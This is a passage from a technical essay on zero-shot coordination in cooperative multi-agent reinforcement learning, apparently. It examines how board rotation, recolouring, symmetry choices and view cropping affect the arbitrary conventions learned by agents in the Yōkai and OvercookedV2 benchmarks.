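| | Card's old cell | Card's new cell | Nearest corner of the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent's view | (5, 4) | (2, 3) | Top left |
| Real board | (4, 5) | (5, 2) | Bottom left |
| Second agent's view | (4, 3) | (3, 6) | Top right |

If the second agent follows the same routine, it expects the first colour at its own top left. It sees a card at the top right instead, so it either misreads the signal or doesn't recognise it.

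What the second agent sees depends only on the difference between the two views. Benintendi and colleagues write the translation from agent j's view to agent i's as φⁱ ∘ (φʲ)⁻¹, which means undoing j's transform and then applying i's. In the example, undoing a quarter turn and applying a half turn leaves a clockwise quarter turn, which moves (2, 3) to (3, 6).

The other differences work in the same way:

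| Second agent's view compared with the first's | Where it sees the card | Nearest corner |
|---|---|---|
| The same | (2, 3) | Top left |
| A quarter turn clockwise | (3, 6) | Top right |
| A half turn | (6, 5) | Bottom right |
| A three-quarter turn clockwise | (5, 2) | Bottom left |

These four cells form an orbit. The two agents' rotations can combine in 16 equally likely ways, and each row of the table covers four of them. The second agent therefore sees the card at its top left in a quarter of episodes, the same as if the first agent had chosen a corner at random. Using each corner for a different message also fails, because the corner by itself gives the second agent no information. Whichever corner the first agent chooses, the second is equally likely to see the card at any of the four.

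Agents can still coordinate on a place once one of them has used it. The rule "collect the first colour around the card my partner moved" refers to the same card in every view, so it still works when the board is rotated.

The program also recolours the board for each agent. Three colours can be ordered in 3! = 6 ways and the board can be rotated in four, so an agent can see the same game in 4 × 6 = 24 ways. The convention "blue cards go to the top left" works only if both agents see the same cards as blue (probability 1/3) and the same corner as the top left (probability 1/4), which happens in one episode in twelve.

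### What has to change together

A transform that changes only part of what an agent sees or does can produce contradictions, which confuse the agent or reveal how its view differs from the real board. Ruhdorfer and colleagues point out that rotating the observations requires rotating the actions too. The way they encode the game determines what else has to change.

The neural network receives an array with 9 rows, 10 columns and 13 numbers in each cell. The first nine columns are the board. According to the 2025 version of Ruhdorfer and colleagues' paper introducing the environment, the tenth column holds information about the hint cards. The program should therefore rotate only the 9×9 board. Two of the 13 numbers give a card's position, and they have to change as well. Otherwise a card might appear at (3, 6) in the rotated array but still carry its real position, (2, 3), and the agent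 could work out the rotation by comparing the two.

The same recolouring has to apply to the cards an agent has looked at and to the hints. If the program swapped red and green on the cards but not on the hints, a correct red-and-blue hint on a red card would appear to lie on a green card, and the agent would take it for a mistake. In most experiments, Ruhdorfer and colleagues kept showing agents the colours of cards they had already looked at, so that memory would not limit them. These colours have to be changed in the same way.

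Hint actions are simpler in Yōkai than in Hanabi. A Hanabi action such as "hint colour 5" names a colour, so the program has to translate it. In Yōkai, an agent chooses one of the hint cards and sees its colours through its own recolouring, so the choice needs no translation. This works only if a hint card's number doesn't reveal its real colours, and it doesn't, because the environment assigns the hints at random in each episode.

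Each move puts one of the nine cards in one of the 81 cells, so there are 729 possible moves. When the agent sees a rotated board, the program has to translate the chosen cell back to the real board, as in the example. Yang's earlier version described moves relative to other cards, such as "above card 7". There, a clockwise quarter turn would change "above" to "to the right of". Ruhdorfer and colleagues switched to fixed cells so that an action would have the same spatial meaning throughout the game, which makes learning more reliable. Fixed cells may also make corner conventions easier to learn, since the same few actions always put cards in the same corner.

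At every step, the program computes a mask of the legal moves and prevents the agent from choosing any others. The mask has to use the agent's coordinates. Suppose the real board has a card at (2, 3), above the block's top-left card, and no other card outside the block. Another card can usually move to (1, 3), just above it. An agent whose view is rotated a quarter turn clockwise sees the card outside the block at (3, 6) and the free cell at (3, 7).

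If the program did not rotate the mask, it would forbid (3, 7), which should be legal, and allow (1, 3), which touches no card in this agent's view. If the agent chose (1, 3), the card would go to (5, 1) on the real board, where it would be cut off from the others.

### Whether card numbers reveal the rotation

Agents also observe an identifying number for each card. Cards look alike face down and they move, so the number helps an agent recognise a card it has seen before. Agents also use it to choose which card to look at or move. These numbers could undo the effect of rotation, depending on how the program assigns them.

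Suppose it numbers the cards from 0 to 8, row by row, according to where they start on the real board. The starting block then looks like this in two of the views:

| Unrotated view | After a clockwise quarter turn |
|---|---|
| 0 1 2 | 6 3 0 |
| 3 4 5 | 7 4 1 |
| 6 7 8 | 8 5 2 |

An agent can work out the real top left from the starting position alone, because the card it sees at its own top left shows how far its view is rotated. Card 0 means no rotation, card 6 a quarter turn, card 8 a half turn and card 2 a three-quarter turn.

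Without working out the rotation, the agents can learn the rule "place the first card next to card 0", which refers to the same real card in both views. This would replace the corner convention with another arbitrary one, which other-play would not penalise. Separate training runs could settle on different card numbers, just as they settle on different corners.

Reshuffling the card numbers in each episode would hide the rotation, but it would not fully solve the problem. If both agents receive the same shuffled numbers, "card 0" is still the same card for both, and they can agree to collect the first colour around it. Numbering the cards by where they start in each agent's own view would work better. Card 0 would then be whichever card starts at the agent's own top left, so the number would add nothing to what the agent can already see, but the agent could still use it to follow the card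 for the rest of the game. Both agents would call the centre card 4, which is harmless because the centre is the same place in every rotation.

| How the program numbers the cards | Numbers reveal the rotation | "Card 0" is the same card for both agents |
|---|---|---|
| By starting place on the real board | Yes | Always |
| At random, with the same numbers for both agents | No | Always |
| By starting place in each agent's own view | No | In a quarter of episodes |

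It is unclear which of these the published experiments used. Ruhdorfer and colleagues describe rotating positions and recolouring cards, but do not mention renumbering the cards. They write in their 2025 version that the environment assigns colours to the numbered cards at random in each episode, but this does not establish whether the numbers follow the starting places. Yang's version also gave each card a fixed number and stored its colour and position separately, but the later environment may not have done the same.

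The public code does not settle the question either, because as of May 2026 the official code page, the University of Stuttgart's *The Yokai Learning Environment* (2025), held only a licence and a notice that it was under construction. The paper's description is not exact enough to reconstruct the program. Its formula gives 780 possible actions for the nine-card game with two players, but the text gives 1,068.

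If the numbers did reveal the rotation, the agents evidently didn't make full use of that information. Rotation would have had little effect on agents that could always recover the real board, so the cross-play scores would hardly have changed. But some runs may have learned to use the numbers in part, or to treat particular numbered cards as landmarks, which could account for some of the remaining SP–XP gap. Training the same agents again with the cards numbered in each agent's own view would show how much of the gap this explains.

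## Yōkai: what rotation and recolouring achieved and which conventions remain

To separate the effects of rotation and recolouring, Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained Yōkai agents in four ways: with no transform, with recolouring only, with rotation only and with both. All the agents learned the two-player, nine-card game by independent PPO. Each kind of training had 12 random seeds, with a billion steps per seed and 5,000 test games.

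The program reminded the agents of the colours of cards they had already looked at. Without this help, other-play agents with the same network scored 0.0 even in self-play, and agents with a stronger form of memory scored only 0.3. The main results therefore concern coordination in an easier version of the game. They are as follows, with standard errors:

| Transform in training | Self-play | Cross-play | SP–XP gap |
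|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 ± 0.3 | 1.6 ± 0.2 | 5.9 |
| Recolouring only | 7.6 ± 0.1 | 2.1 ± 0.6 | 5.5 |
| Rotation only | 6.4 ± 0.3 | 4.8 ± 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Both | 6.6 ± 0.2 | 4.8 ± 0.1 | 1.8 |

Rotation alone tripled the cross-play score. Recolouring alone raised it by 0.5, which is within the margin of error, and adding recolouring to rotation made no measurable difference. Conventions about position evidently caused most of the loss in cross-play score.

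Colour may still have played a part in those conventions. The rule "blue cards go to the top left" depends on both colour and place, so rotation alone disrupts it. Recolouring can add something only against rules that depend on colour but not place, such as "collect blue first". Agents may have had little use for such rules, because the first player's two opening looks reveal no blue card in 15 of 36 cases, whereas "collect the first colour you find" always applies.

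Recolouring helped greatly in Hanabi, but on its own it barely improved cross-play in Yōkai. A designer could not have seen this from self-play scores, because the agents with recolouring only had the highest of the four. Ruhdorfer and colleagues ask how well other-play works when the designer knows only some of the symmetries. In Yōkai it depends on which ones, since leaving out recolouring did not lower the cross-play score, while leaving out rotation cut it by more than half.

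Rotation also lowered the self-play score by about a point. Some loss is to be expected, since the corner routine saves looks and hints, and agents with rotated views have to do without it. But rotation may also make the game harder to learn. The results with both transforms depended heavily on the entropy coefficient, α:

| α | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.03 | 6.2 | 4.2 |
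| 0.05 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

At the lowest setting, agents with both transforms did worse with strangers than agents with no transform did at 0.05. The transforms stop a corner convention from earning reward, but the agents still need to explore to find a better way to play.

### Knowing when to stop

With correct hints, a win after six turns earns 8 points, compared with 4 for a win at the end. If a loss counts as 0, even a pair certain to win by playing on would score more on average by stopping after six turns, provided the colours are more likely than not to be grouped already.

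Ruhdorfer and colleagues measured how often agents stopped early and what share of those stops won the game. They use that share to measure calibration, since an agent with accurate beliefs should rarely stop too soon.

| Transform in training | Games stopped early, self-play and cross-play | Early stops that won, self-play and cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89%, 35% | 92%, 50% |
| Recolouring only | 97%, 39% | 100%, 55% |
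| Rotation only | 82%, 74% | 86%, 85% |
| Both | 90%, 75% | 93%, 83% |

When paired with strangers, agents that had trained without a transform stopped much less often and lost half the games they stopped. At that rate, stopping after six turns earns 4 points on average, no more than a guaranteed win at the end.

Agents with both transforms did much better, but with strangers they were still less willing to stop early, and less accurate when they did, than with their training partners. They stopped early and won in 84% of self-play games and 63% of cross-play games. If only their accuracy had fallen, the cross-play figure would have been about 75%, and if only their willingness to stop had fallen, about 70%. The lower accuracy matters more for diagnosis because an agent that stops too soon has formed a false belief about the board, probably by reading something into a partner's move that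 the partner didn't mean.

### High-entropy training and off-belief learning

The best alternative to other-play was high-entropy training, which uses no transform. Ruhdorfer and colleagues raised α from 0.05 to 0.07 and lowered λ, which sets the agents' reliance on the critic, from 0.95 to 0.85. This raised the cross-play score from 1.6 to 4.1 ± 0.8 and left self-play at 7.5. High-entropy training thus achieved most of what rotation did, without requiring the designer to know that the board can be rotated.

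Raising the entropy further would probably not help, because Forkel and colleagues found that agents stop learning effectively before the gap closes. Combining rotation with the lower λ might work better than either alone, but neither group reports trying it.

Off-belief learning did worse. Its five levels scored between 4.0 and 4.8 in self-play and between 2.1 and 2.8 in cross-play. Self-play improved at every level, but cross-play did not improve consistently, and Ruhdorfer and colleagues do not explain why.

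Hints in Yōkai can be false. First-level agents interpret past actions as random, and a random player would put hints on cards regardless of their colour, so these agents can learn nothing about a card from the hint on it. Correct hints add to the score, so first-level agents have a reason to place them truthfully, and agents at the next level can begin to rely on them. The training curves fit this account, because the network that predicts hidden colours improved greatly when it began learning from first-level agents instead of random play, and hardly at all after that.

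The method also needs a lot of computation in Yōkai, because it has to simulate play until the same agent acts again. This takes two steps in two-player Hanabi but eight in Yōkai, where each turn has four steps.

In Hanabi, high-entropy training had the highest cross-play score, followed by off-belief learning and then other-play. Ruhdorfer and colleagues report that in Yōkai other-play comes first, high-entropy training second and off-belief learning last. Off-belief learning clearly ranks lower in Yōkai, but the order of the other two is uncertain because their scores differ by 0.7 points and the high-entropy score has a standard error of 0.8. The Hanabi ranking also combines results from different research teams, learning methods and networks. Still, a method's success in Hanabi is evidently a poor predictor of how it will do on a board.

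### Three and four players

With more players, each has fewer turns in which to look at cards and more partners to interpret.

| Players | Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No transform | 7.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | High entropy | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | Other-play | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 4 | No transform | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | High entropy | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | Other-play | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The three-player high-entropy agents are the clearest case in Yōkai of a small gap that doesn't indicate good play. They have no gap because they stop before anyone has looked at a card. A three-player win at that point is worth 25 points, and the colours are already grouped in 1 of every 28 games, so stopping immediately scores 25/28, or about 0.9 points, on average.

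Other-play still had the highest cross-play score with three players, but its self-play score was less than half of what agents reached without a transform. One reason may be that players' separate views match less often as players are added. Two players have the same rotation in a quarter of episodes, but three do in only a sixteenth. With four players, and in the original game with 16 cards, agents can hardly play even with their training partners, so cross-play scores there are weak evidence about conventions.

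### How people did, and what the agents believed

Five people, aged 24 to 28, played 25 games in pairs and averaged 5.7 ± 0.5 points. This was more than any method scored in two-player cross-play, but less than agents without a transform scored in self-play. People stopped early in 65% of games and won all of those games. Unlike the agents, they had to remember the cards.

But the comparison with cross-play isn't quite fair to the agents. Each pair of people had a practice game and then played five games together, so they could get used to each other, while agents from different training runs had no such chance. People also sat at the same table, where places have a shared meaning. With five participants, the human score can only be a rough illustration, which is how Ruhdorfer and colleagues present it.

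Linear probes were used to find out what the agents believed about the cards. A linear probe is a simple formula fitted to predict something from a network's internal activity. Each probe predicted the colour of the card at one of the board's 81 cells from the agent's memory state. The predictions were better than chance in self-play and became less accurate in cross-play for every method. For cards that the agent had not looked at, only the memory states of other-play and off-belief agents allowed better predictions than chance.

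This fits the idea that agents misread strangers' moves and so lose track of the cards. However, the researchers fitted the probes to self-play games only. Playing with strangers leads to unfamiliar positions, in which an agent might hold the same beliefs in a form the probes don't detect. Fitting new probes to cross-play games would show whether the information is missing or just stored differently.

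### What rotations and reflections leave in place

Geometry shows which conventions can survive rotation, but nobody has measured which of them trained agents use. Four of a square board's eight symmetries are rotations, counting the one that leaves the board as it is. The other four are reflections: left to right, top to bottom, and across each diagonal. The reflections are symmetries of Yōkai for the same reasons as the rotations, but Ruhdorfer and colleagues used only the rotations.

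Rotations preserve handedness, the difference between clockwise and anticlockwise. Suppose a pair collects the first colour at any corner of the starting block, and the second colour at the next corner clockwise. A rotation moves both colours by the same number of corners, so the second is still one corner clockwise from the first. Both partners see the same rule however their boards are turned, and training still rewards it. Another run could learn "anticlockwise" instead, with equal success.

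A reflection carries corner c to m − c for some fixed m. The second colour then appears at m − c − 1, one corner anticlockwise from the first. In the coordinates of the 9×9 grid, suppose the first colour starts a group at (2, 3), just above the block's top-left card, and the second at (3, 6), just right of its top-right card. These are the views of three partners:

| Partner's view | First colour | Second colour | Direction from first to second |
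|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | (2, 3) | (3, 6) | Clockwise |
| Half turn | (6, 5) | (5, 2) | Clockwise |
| Reflected left to right | (2, 5) | (3, 2) | Anticlockwise |

A designer could instead use the left-to-right and top-to-bottom reflections together with the half turn and the unchanged view. These four views also make it impossible to agree on the top-left corner, and they disrupt "clockwise", but they keep rows as rows and columns as columns. A pair can therefore keep the rule "put the second colour at the other corner in the same row", or "extend each group along its row first", while another pair might use columns. A quarter turn would disrupt these rules because it turns rows into columns.

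Using all eight symmetries removes handedness and the difference between rows and columns, but not the difference between near and far. Every view preserves which corners are opposite and which are adjacent. If the first colour is at one corner, one run can therefore learn to collect the second colour at the opposite corner, and another run can learn to collect it at an adjacent one.

The table gives the share of episodes in which each rule holds in the partner's view as well, if both partners draw their views independently from the same set:

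| Rule | Four rotations | Axis reflections and half turn | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First colour at the top left | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Second colour at the next corner clockwise | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Second colour at the other corner in the row | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Second colour at the opposite corner | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Agents can also use position to send a message without agreeing on a particular place. Suppose the first player moves the centre card. The other eight cards form a ring, and the moved card can go to any of the 12 cells along its outside, three on each side. Under rotations, these cells fall into three orbits of four: the first, middle and last cells on each side, going clockwise. A partner can always tell which kind of cell the player chose, so a pair can give the move three different meanings. If the transforms include reflections, the first and last cells merge into one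 orbit of eight, leaving two meanings. In either case, separate runs can assign the meanings differently. No transform of the grid prevents this, because none changes which orbit a cell is in, just as recolouring doesn't change "a hint of any colour means play your fifth card".

### Order, timing and the edge of the board

Many possible conventions in Yōkai don't involve position. After one player looks at two cards, the next can look at the same two, so that both know them, or at others, so that the team has seen more. Ruhdorfer and colleagues say that agents will differ in which they choose. A player who expects their partner to check the same cards may treat the partner's next move as a response to those cards, when the partner actually looked at others.

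When to end the game can also depend on a convention. A player who completes the last group must wait until their next turn to end the game, but their partner can end it immediately. One pair might learn that turning over a new hint means "not yet" and placing a hint means "stop now", while another pair might learn the reverse. Rotating or recolouring the board doesn't affect these conventions, because it doesn't change the order of turns or the kind of action a player takes. Some of these conventions may be better than others, and so not entirely arbitrary, but the difference may be too small for agents to detect in training.

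Shifting the whole layout by a cell is not quite a symmetry on the 9×9 grid. The starting block is always in the centre, with three free cells on each side. Shifting it one cell to the left leaves two free cells on the left and four on the right, which changes both the starting position and the legal moves near the edge. On a table with no edges, a shift would make no difference to the game, because only contact between cards matters.

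The edge of the board matters little in practice, since trained agents rarely placed cards there. A designer could show each agent a shifted view on a larger grid. Shifts of up to three cells in every direction would require a 15-by-15 grid to hold the whole board, which would increase the number of possible card moves from 729 to 2,025. The benefit would probably be small, because agents could still use any convention that refers to the block instead of the edge. They see where the block starts in their own view and can remember it.

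### The difficulty of listing every symmetry

Ruhdorfer and colleagues say that nobody can list every class of symmetry in a sufficiently complex game, and they chose colours and rotations as the most obvious in Yōkai. Reflections are easy to add once someone has thought of them. A designer could also overlook the symmetry of renumbering the cards, because the boxed game has no card numbers.

Finding a game's symmetries by computer is hard in general. Treutlein and colleagues note that finding the symmetries of a Dec-POMDP is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks of points and lines have the same structure. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* proves a similar result for simpler games. Even deciding whether a game has any symmetry besides leaving everything in place is as hard as the same question about a graph, including when the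 game has only two players who share all their rewards. These results assume that the game has already been described completely, but Yōkai has far too many possible positions to write out.

Learning symmetries from trained policies avoids the need for such a description, but the method that Muglich and colleagues used in Hanabi exchanges two actions at a time. Hanabi has only 190 pairs of actions to exchange, whereas Yōkai has 569,778, based on the 1,068 actions that Ruhdorfer and colleagues count. A search that tries one exchange at a time would also miss rotations, because a quarter turn alters 720 of the 729 moves at once, changing the target cell of every move except those to the centre of the grid.

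### Three explanations for the remaining gap

Agents trained with both rotation and recolouring still score 1.8 points less with strangers than with their training partners. The gap may remain because the designers missed some symmetries, because distinct solutions score equally well, or because training fell short of what the objective allows.

A single missed symmetry could explain the overall cross-play score of 4.8. If half the runs learned "clockwise" and half "anticlockwise", about half the pairs would disagree. If pairs that agreed averaged 6.6 and pairs that disagreed averaged 3.0, the overall score would be 4.8.

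In a tie, two solutions are equally good but no symmetry maps one to the other, as with "repeat" and "switch" in the two-stage lever game. "Opposite corner" and "adjacent corner" could be such a pair. Adding more transforms would not resolve a tie.

One result also suggests that training can fall short. When Ruhdorfer and colleagues added a hidden layer to the network, the agents never stopped early and scored exactly 4.0 in self-play. They had apparently learned to win every game only by playing it to the end. Agents in the main experiment may have similar weaknesses, or may still rely slightly on a corner or colour that the transforms should have taught them to ignore.

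Pairing an agent with relabelled copies of itself would help to tell these explanations apart. Muglich and colleagues define incompatible symmetry breaking in this way: a policy breaks a symmetry if it scores less with its own relabelled copy than with its original partner. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Pairing | Missed symmetry | Tie | Imperfect training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with its own rotated or recoloured copy | Full score | Full score | Lower score |
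| Agent with its own reflected or renumbered copy | Lower score | Full score | Much the same as with rotated copies |
| Agents from two runs, one of them relabelled in the best way | Full score | Low score for some pairs | Lower score for most pairs |

For the last pairing, the researcher would try every known symmetry on one agent and keep whichever scores best. The researcher should then measure the final score on different games, because the best of many noisy results tends to be too high.

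A similar comparison in Hanabi used agents that Muglich and colleagues had trained with learned relabellings. They scored 23.74 in self-play, 23.59 with relabelled copies of their training partners, and 21.64 with agents from other runs. Training had made them almost unaffected by the relabellings it used, so nearly all the loss with agents from other runs came from differences between runs that those relabellings didn't cover.

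If relabelled copies did score less in Yōkai, researchers could measure how much this affects cross-play by averaging each agent's behaviour over its possible views, as Muglich and colleagues did in Hanabi. There are only 24 views, so it should be possible to use all of them. A higher cross-play score after averaging would suggest that training was imperfect. In Hanabi, averaging over all 120 colourings raised the median cross-play score of one group of other-play agents only from 8.14 to 8.70.

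Missed symmetries and ties are harder to separate, because a pair of runs may differ by a symmetry that nobody has thought of. Muglich and colleagues also describe a second way of learning relabellings that could help. It searches for the relabelling of one trained policy that scores best with another. If a relabelling restored the full score, the researcher could check whether it leaves the rules of Yōkai unchanged. If it does, it is a missed symmetry and belongs on the list. A failed search would be weaker evidence for a tie, because the search might have missed a relabelling that works.

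Ties should also divide the runs into groups, with high scores within each group and low scores between groups, as Treutlein and colleagues found in their lever games. Their remedy, a shared tie-breaking function, would take a lot of computing time to test here. Ten designers with eight policies each would need 80 training runs of 6 to 12 hours, or 480 to 960 GPU hours in total. Testing the existing agents with reflected copies of themselves requires no new training, so it would be the natural place to start.

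## OvercookedV2: conventions tied to fixed kitchen positions

Rotation disrupts the corner convention in Yōkai because the starting block looks the same from all four sides. Most game maps are less regular. OvercookedV2 is a cooking game set in small kitchens with fixed fittings, so agents can tie conventions to particular places. Rotating the map does little to prevent this.

In the original Overcooked benchmark, two cooks share a kitchen on a grid, and both see all of it. They put three ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it for a shared reward. Agents from separate training runs often fail together in this game. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found that incompatible conventions are usually not the main reason.

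They illustrate the other reason with a variant of the pet game in which Alice can press any button. Each button controls two light bulbs, an even-numbered one that lights for a cat and an odd-numbered one for a dog, and Bob sees which bulb is lit. The players don't need to agree on a code, but self-play agents still fail with strangers, because each Alice settles on particular buttons and the Bob trained with her never learns what the other bulbs mean. A Bob trained with an Alice who presses buttons at random succeeds with everyone.

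Gessler and colleagues tested how far this explains the failures in Overcooked. They trained ten pairs of agents, played them in every combination and stored every tenth state. They continued self-play training from the stored states, and repeated the procedure ten times. No agent trained with a partner from another run, but each learned to handle the situations such partners create. The extra training raised the cross-play score from 59 to 140 in the largest kitchen, and from 138 to 193 in another, close to the 200 that agents scored in self-play.

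### Demo Cook Simple

OvercookedV2 gives the agents private information. Each agent sees only the cells within two steps of it, and a display in the kitchen shows which of two soups to make. A correct delivery earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. After each correct delivery, the game picks the next soup at random. Because of the penalty, an agent that ignores its partner and delivers the two soups in turn would earn nothing on average.

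In the layout called Demo Cook Simple, only one agent can see the display. CoGrid's *Overcooked V2*, a separate implementation of the game, gives a map of it, redrawn here with different letters:

```
# # # # # R B # O # #
O . . . . . . # . . D
# . . . . . . P . . X
T . . . . . . # . . D
# # # # # R B # T # #
```

Dots are floor and # is wall or counter. O, T and B are onions, tomatoes and broccoli, R is the recipe display, P is the pot, D is the plates and X is the delivery point. Each soup is made from three onions or three tomatoes. The right-hand agent has everything it needs to make either soup, but it can't read the recipe display because it sees only two columns away, and even beside the pot it is three columns from the display.

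The left-hand agent can show its partner the recipe by carrying an onion or a tomato to the pot. A stranger could understand this, but fetching the ingredient means walking the length of the room. It would be faster to put broccoli, which neither soup uses, on the counter above the pot for onion soup or below it for tomato soup. Another pair could give the two counters the opposite meanings. If agents from the two pairs played together, the right-hand agent would make the wrong soup every time.

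Gessler and colleagues saw self-play agents use such codes, for example by placing an ingredient on the middle counter. When paired with partners they hadn't trained with, the agents stopped working altogether or kept delivering the wrong soup.

*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) found statistical signs of conventions about position in the original game too. One agent's action helped predict what the other did at the same moment in all five kitchens, but an agent's past behaviour helped predict its partner's next action in only two. An agent's private information helped predict its partner's actions in nine of OvercookedV2's 11 layouts, compared with one of the original five.

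### What swapping the ingredients does

For other-play, Gessler and colleagues swapped the two soup ingredients at random in each agent's view. The swap applied to the display, the ingredient supplies, the dishes and any loose ingredients. They switched it off for testing.

This disrupts the broccoli code if the agents learn it by name, as "above means onion". But the swap does not change where anything is. Onions may look like tomatoes to an agent, but they are still at the top of the kitchen. The agents can therefore learn the code by side instead: "put the broccoli on the side where the right ingredient is kept". When the game asks for onion soup, the two versions work out as follows:

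| Whose view is swapped | Code by name: broccoli, soup made | Code by side: broccoli, soup made |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Above, onion | Above, onion |
| Left-hand agent's | Below, tomato | Above, onion |
| Right-hand agent's | Above, tomato | Above, onion |
| Both | Below, onion | Above, onion |

The code by name fails in half the episodes, so its average reward is zero. The code by side always works, and so does its reverse, "put the broccoli on the side away from the right ingredient". Agents trained in separate runs could learn either one. They could also learn either "make soup from whatever your partner puts on the counter" or "make soup from the other ingredient". With only two ingredients, swapping them leaves both rules unchanged.

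The swap had little effect in Demo Cook Simple, where cross-play rose from 36 to 47 and self-play fell from 172 to 149. Cross-play rose more in two layouts where agents can't demonstrate the recipe by cooking, from −55 to 4 in one and from −81 to −3 in the other. But agents would also score near 0 by guessing or by delivering nothing, so the swap seems to have prevented consistent misunderstandings without giving the agents a way to communicate.

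### Why rotation is not a ready remedy

A program could show each agent a randomly rotated kitchen and translate its moves to match, as in Yōkai. But a half turn puts the larger room on the right, and a quarter turn makes the kitchen tall and narrow, so an agent could learn to recognise each view and find the same counter in all of them, unlike in Yōkai.

If a symmetry has to preserve the starting states, neither rotation nor the ingredient swap is a symmetry of this game. No episode begins in a rotated kitchen, and the swap puts tomatoes where the onions should be.

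CoGrid's map does have one symmetry, which combines the two changes. If the program flips the kitchen top to bottom, swaps the ingredients and exchanges the moves "up" and "down", the kitchen looks the same as before. The counters above and below the pot therefore belong to the same orbit. But even this transform leaves the broccoli code in place, because it moves the onions and the broccoli together, so broccoli on the onions' side stays on their side.

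Gessler and colleagues point out that each layout has its own symmetries, so a designer can't write one list of symmetries for the whole game. A completely irregular kitchen would have none, making other-play the same as self-play. Muglich and colleagues note that agents can form overly specific conventions even in games without symmetries. Their learned relabellings might help here, since reversing the broccoli code would hardly change a pair's score.

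Another remedy is to change the kitchen itself from one episode to the next. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) first tried this on a simple game in which two agents must go to different green squares. On a fixed map where both squares are equally far away, they expected each self-play pair to settle on a rule such as "red goes up, blue goes down", and these agents coordinated poorly with unfamiliar partners. Agents trained with random starting points and goals scored 0.931 in cross-play on the same map, which they had never seen, while an ideal partner would have scored 0.955.

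Jha and colleagues then built a generator for the original Overcooked that can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens, and rotated them at random. Both agents see the same kitchen in the same orientation, so this is ordinary domain randomisation. Partners can still share a rule about "up", but a rule tied to one counter helps little when the counter keeps moving.

### Cropping the view

Benintendi and colleagues kept the kitchen fixed and changed how each agent sees it. In the original study, an agent's observation is an array that covers every cell of the kitchen, with zeros for the cells out of view. The counter above the pot is always at the same position in this array, so the network can easily learn a rule about it. Benintendi and colleagues cropped the observation to the area around the agent, with the agent at the centre, so the same counter appears at different positions as the agent moves.

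The idea came from research on single-player games. In *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) trained agents on five levels of a game based on *The Legend of Zelda* and tested them on 45 others. Agents that saw the whole level won 0.4% of the new levels. This rose to 1.0% when the view was centred on the character, to 5.2% when it was also cropped, and to 22.0% when it was also rotated so that the character always faced up.

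In Demo Cook Simple, the cross-play scores were as follows, with standard errors:

| Training | Padded map (Gessler and colleagues) | Cropped view (Benintendi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 36 ± 26 | 104.2 ± 17.8 |
| Other-play with the ingredient swap | 47 ± 15.2 | 116.8 ± 10.9 |
| Self-play from stored states | 112 ± 16 | – |

The standard errors here are the original study's standard deviations divided by the square root of ten, its number of runs. This calculation reproduces the 15.2 that Benintendi and colleagues quote.

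Scores differ by about 70 points between the two studies, with or without the swap. The swap adds 11 points in one study and 12.6 in the other, less than the margin of error in both. Most of the improvement in other-play between the studies therefore does not come from relabelling.

The gain may not all be due to the crop, however. Benintendi and colleagues also used images instead of symbolic arrays, a different network and different training settings, and they present the older score only as a reference. They attribute the gain to the crop and write that with padded views their agents formed additional conventions tied to fixed positions, but they give no score for padded views in their own program. Training agents in a single program with and without the crop, and with and without the swap, would show how much of the gain comes from the crop.

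Even if the crop caused the whole gain, it may not have done so by preventing conventions. Self-play from stored states reached 112 with neither a crop nor a relabelling, because the agents had met more situations. A crop could help in the same way, since it makes situations in different parts of the kitchen look more alike. The scores don't show whether the crop prevented conventions or helped agents cope better when a partner does something unexpected.

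Self-play agents with cropped views still scored 63 points more with their training partners (167.6) than with strangers. High-entropy training scored 125.3 ± 14.4 in cross-play at its best setting, and a method that shows each agent where its partner is attending scored 132.2 ± 3.0.

### What a crop leaves and what it costs

Unlike other-play, cropping the agents' views doesn't reduce the training reward from any convention. Both agents get the same kind of view in the same orientation, so a pair that finds the broccoli code scores as well as it would without the crop. The crop only hides the absolute position of what the agent sees, which makes some rules harder for the network to learn.

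It doesn't prevent rules based on landmarks. An agent standing next to the pot can see the pot and the counters above and below it, which is all it needs to interpret the broccoli. In CoGrid's map, an agent can work out exactly where it is, because each of the 24 floor cells has a different view of the fittings. A network could in principle relearn every rule about absolute position this way, though this would be harder.

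In a simplified game used by Ye and colleagues, the key and the door were always to the left of the character during training, and the agents learned to go left instead of looking for them. They continued to do so with cropped and rotated views by exploiting a much smaller clue, the direction the character faced in its picture. Ye and colleagues had to replace the picture with a plain square to remove this clue.

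Cropping usually prevents the agent from seeing the rest of the map. In Demo Cook Simple, agents in the original study could already see only two steps in each direction. In a game like Yōkai, where agents see the whole board, a crop could remove cards they need to know about.

A narrow view also limits useful communication. In the games that Benintendi and colleagues analysed, the two agents' views overlapped in only about 262 of 400 steps, and when they did, they shared 11 cells on average. An agent that carries an onion to the pot while its partner is elsewhere has to rely on the partner noticing the onion later.

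Gessler and colleagues gave their network a memory so that agents could remember the recipe after leaving the display. But Tessera and colleagues found no significant benefit from memory in any of the 11 OvercookedV2 layouts they tested. Agents may be able to use their own position as a reminder of the recipe. In Demo Cook Simple, for example, the left-hand agent could move to the top row while the onion soup recipe is still in view, then follow that row to the onions. It would not need memory, but it would need to recognise which row it is in, and a cropped view shows this only if a wall or another landmark is close enough to see.

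## Card-picking and foraging games: when no convention is left to coordinate on

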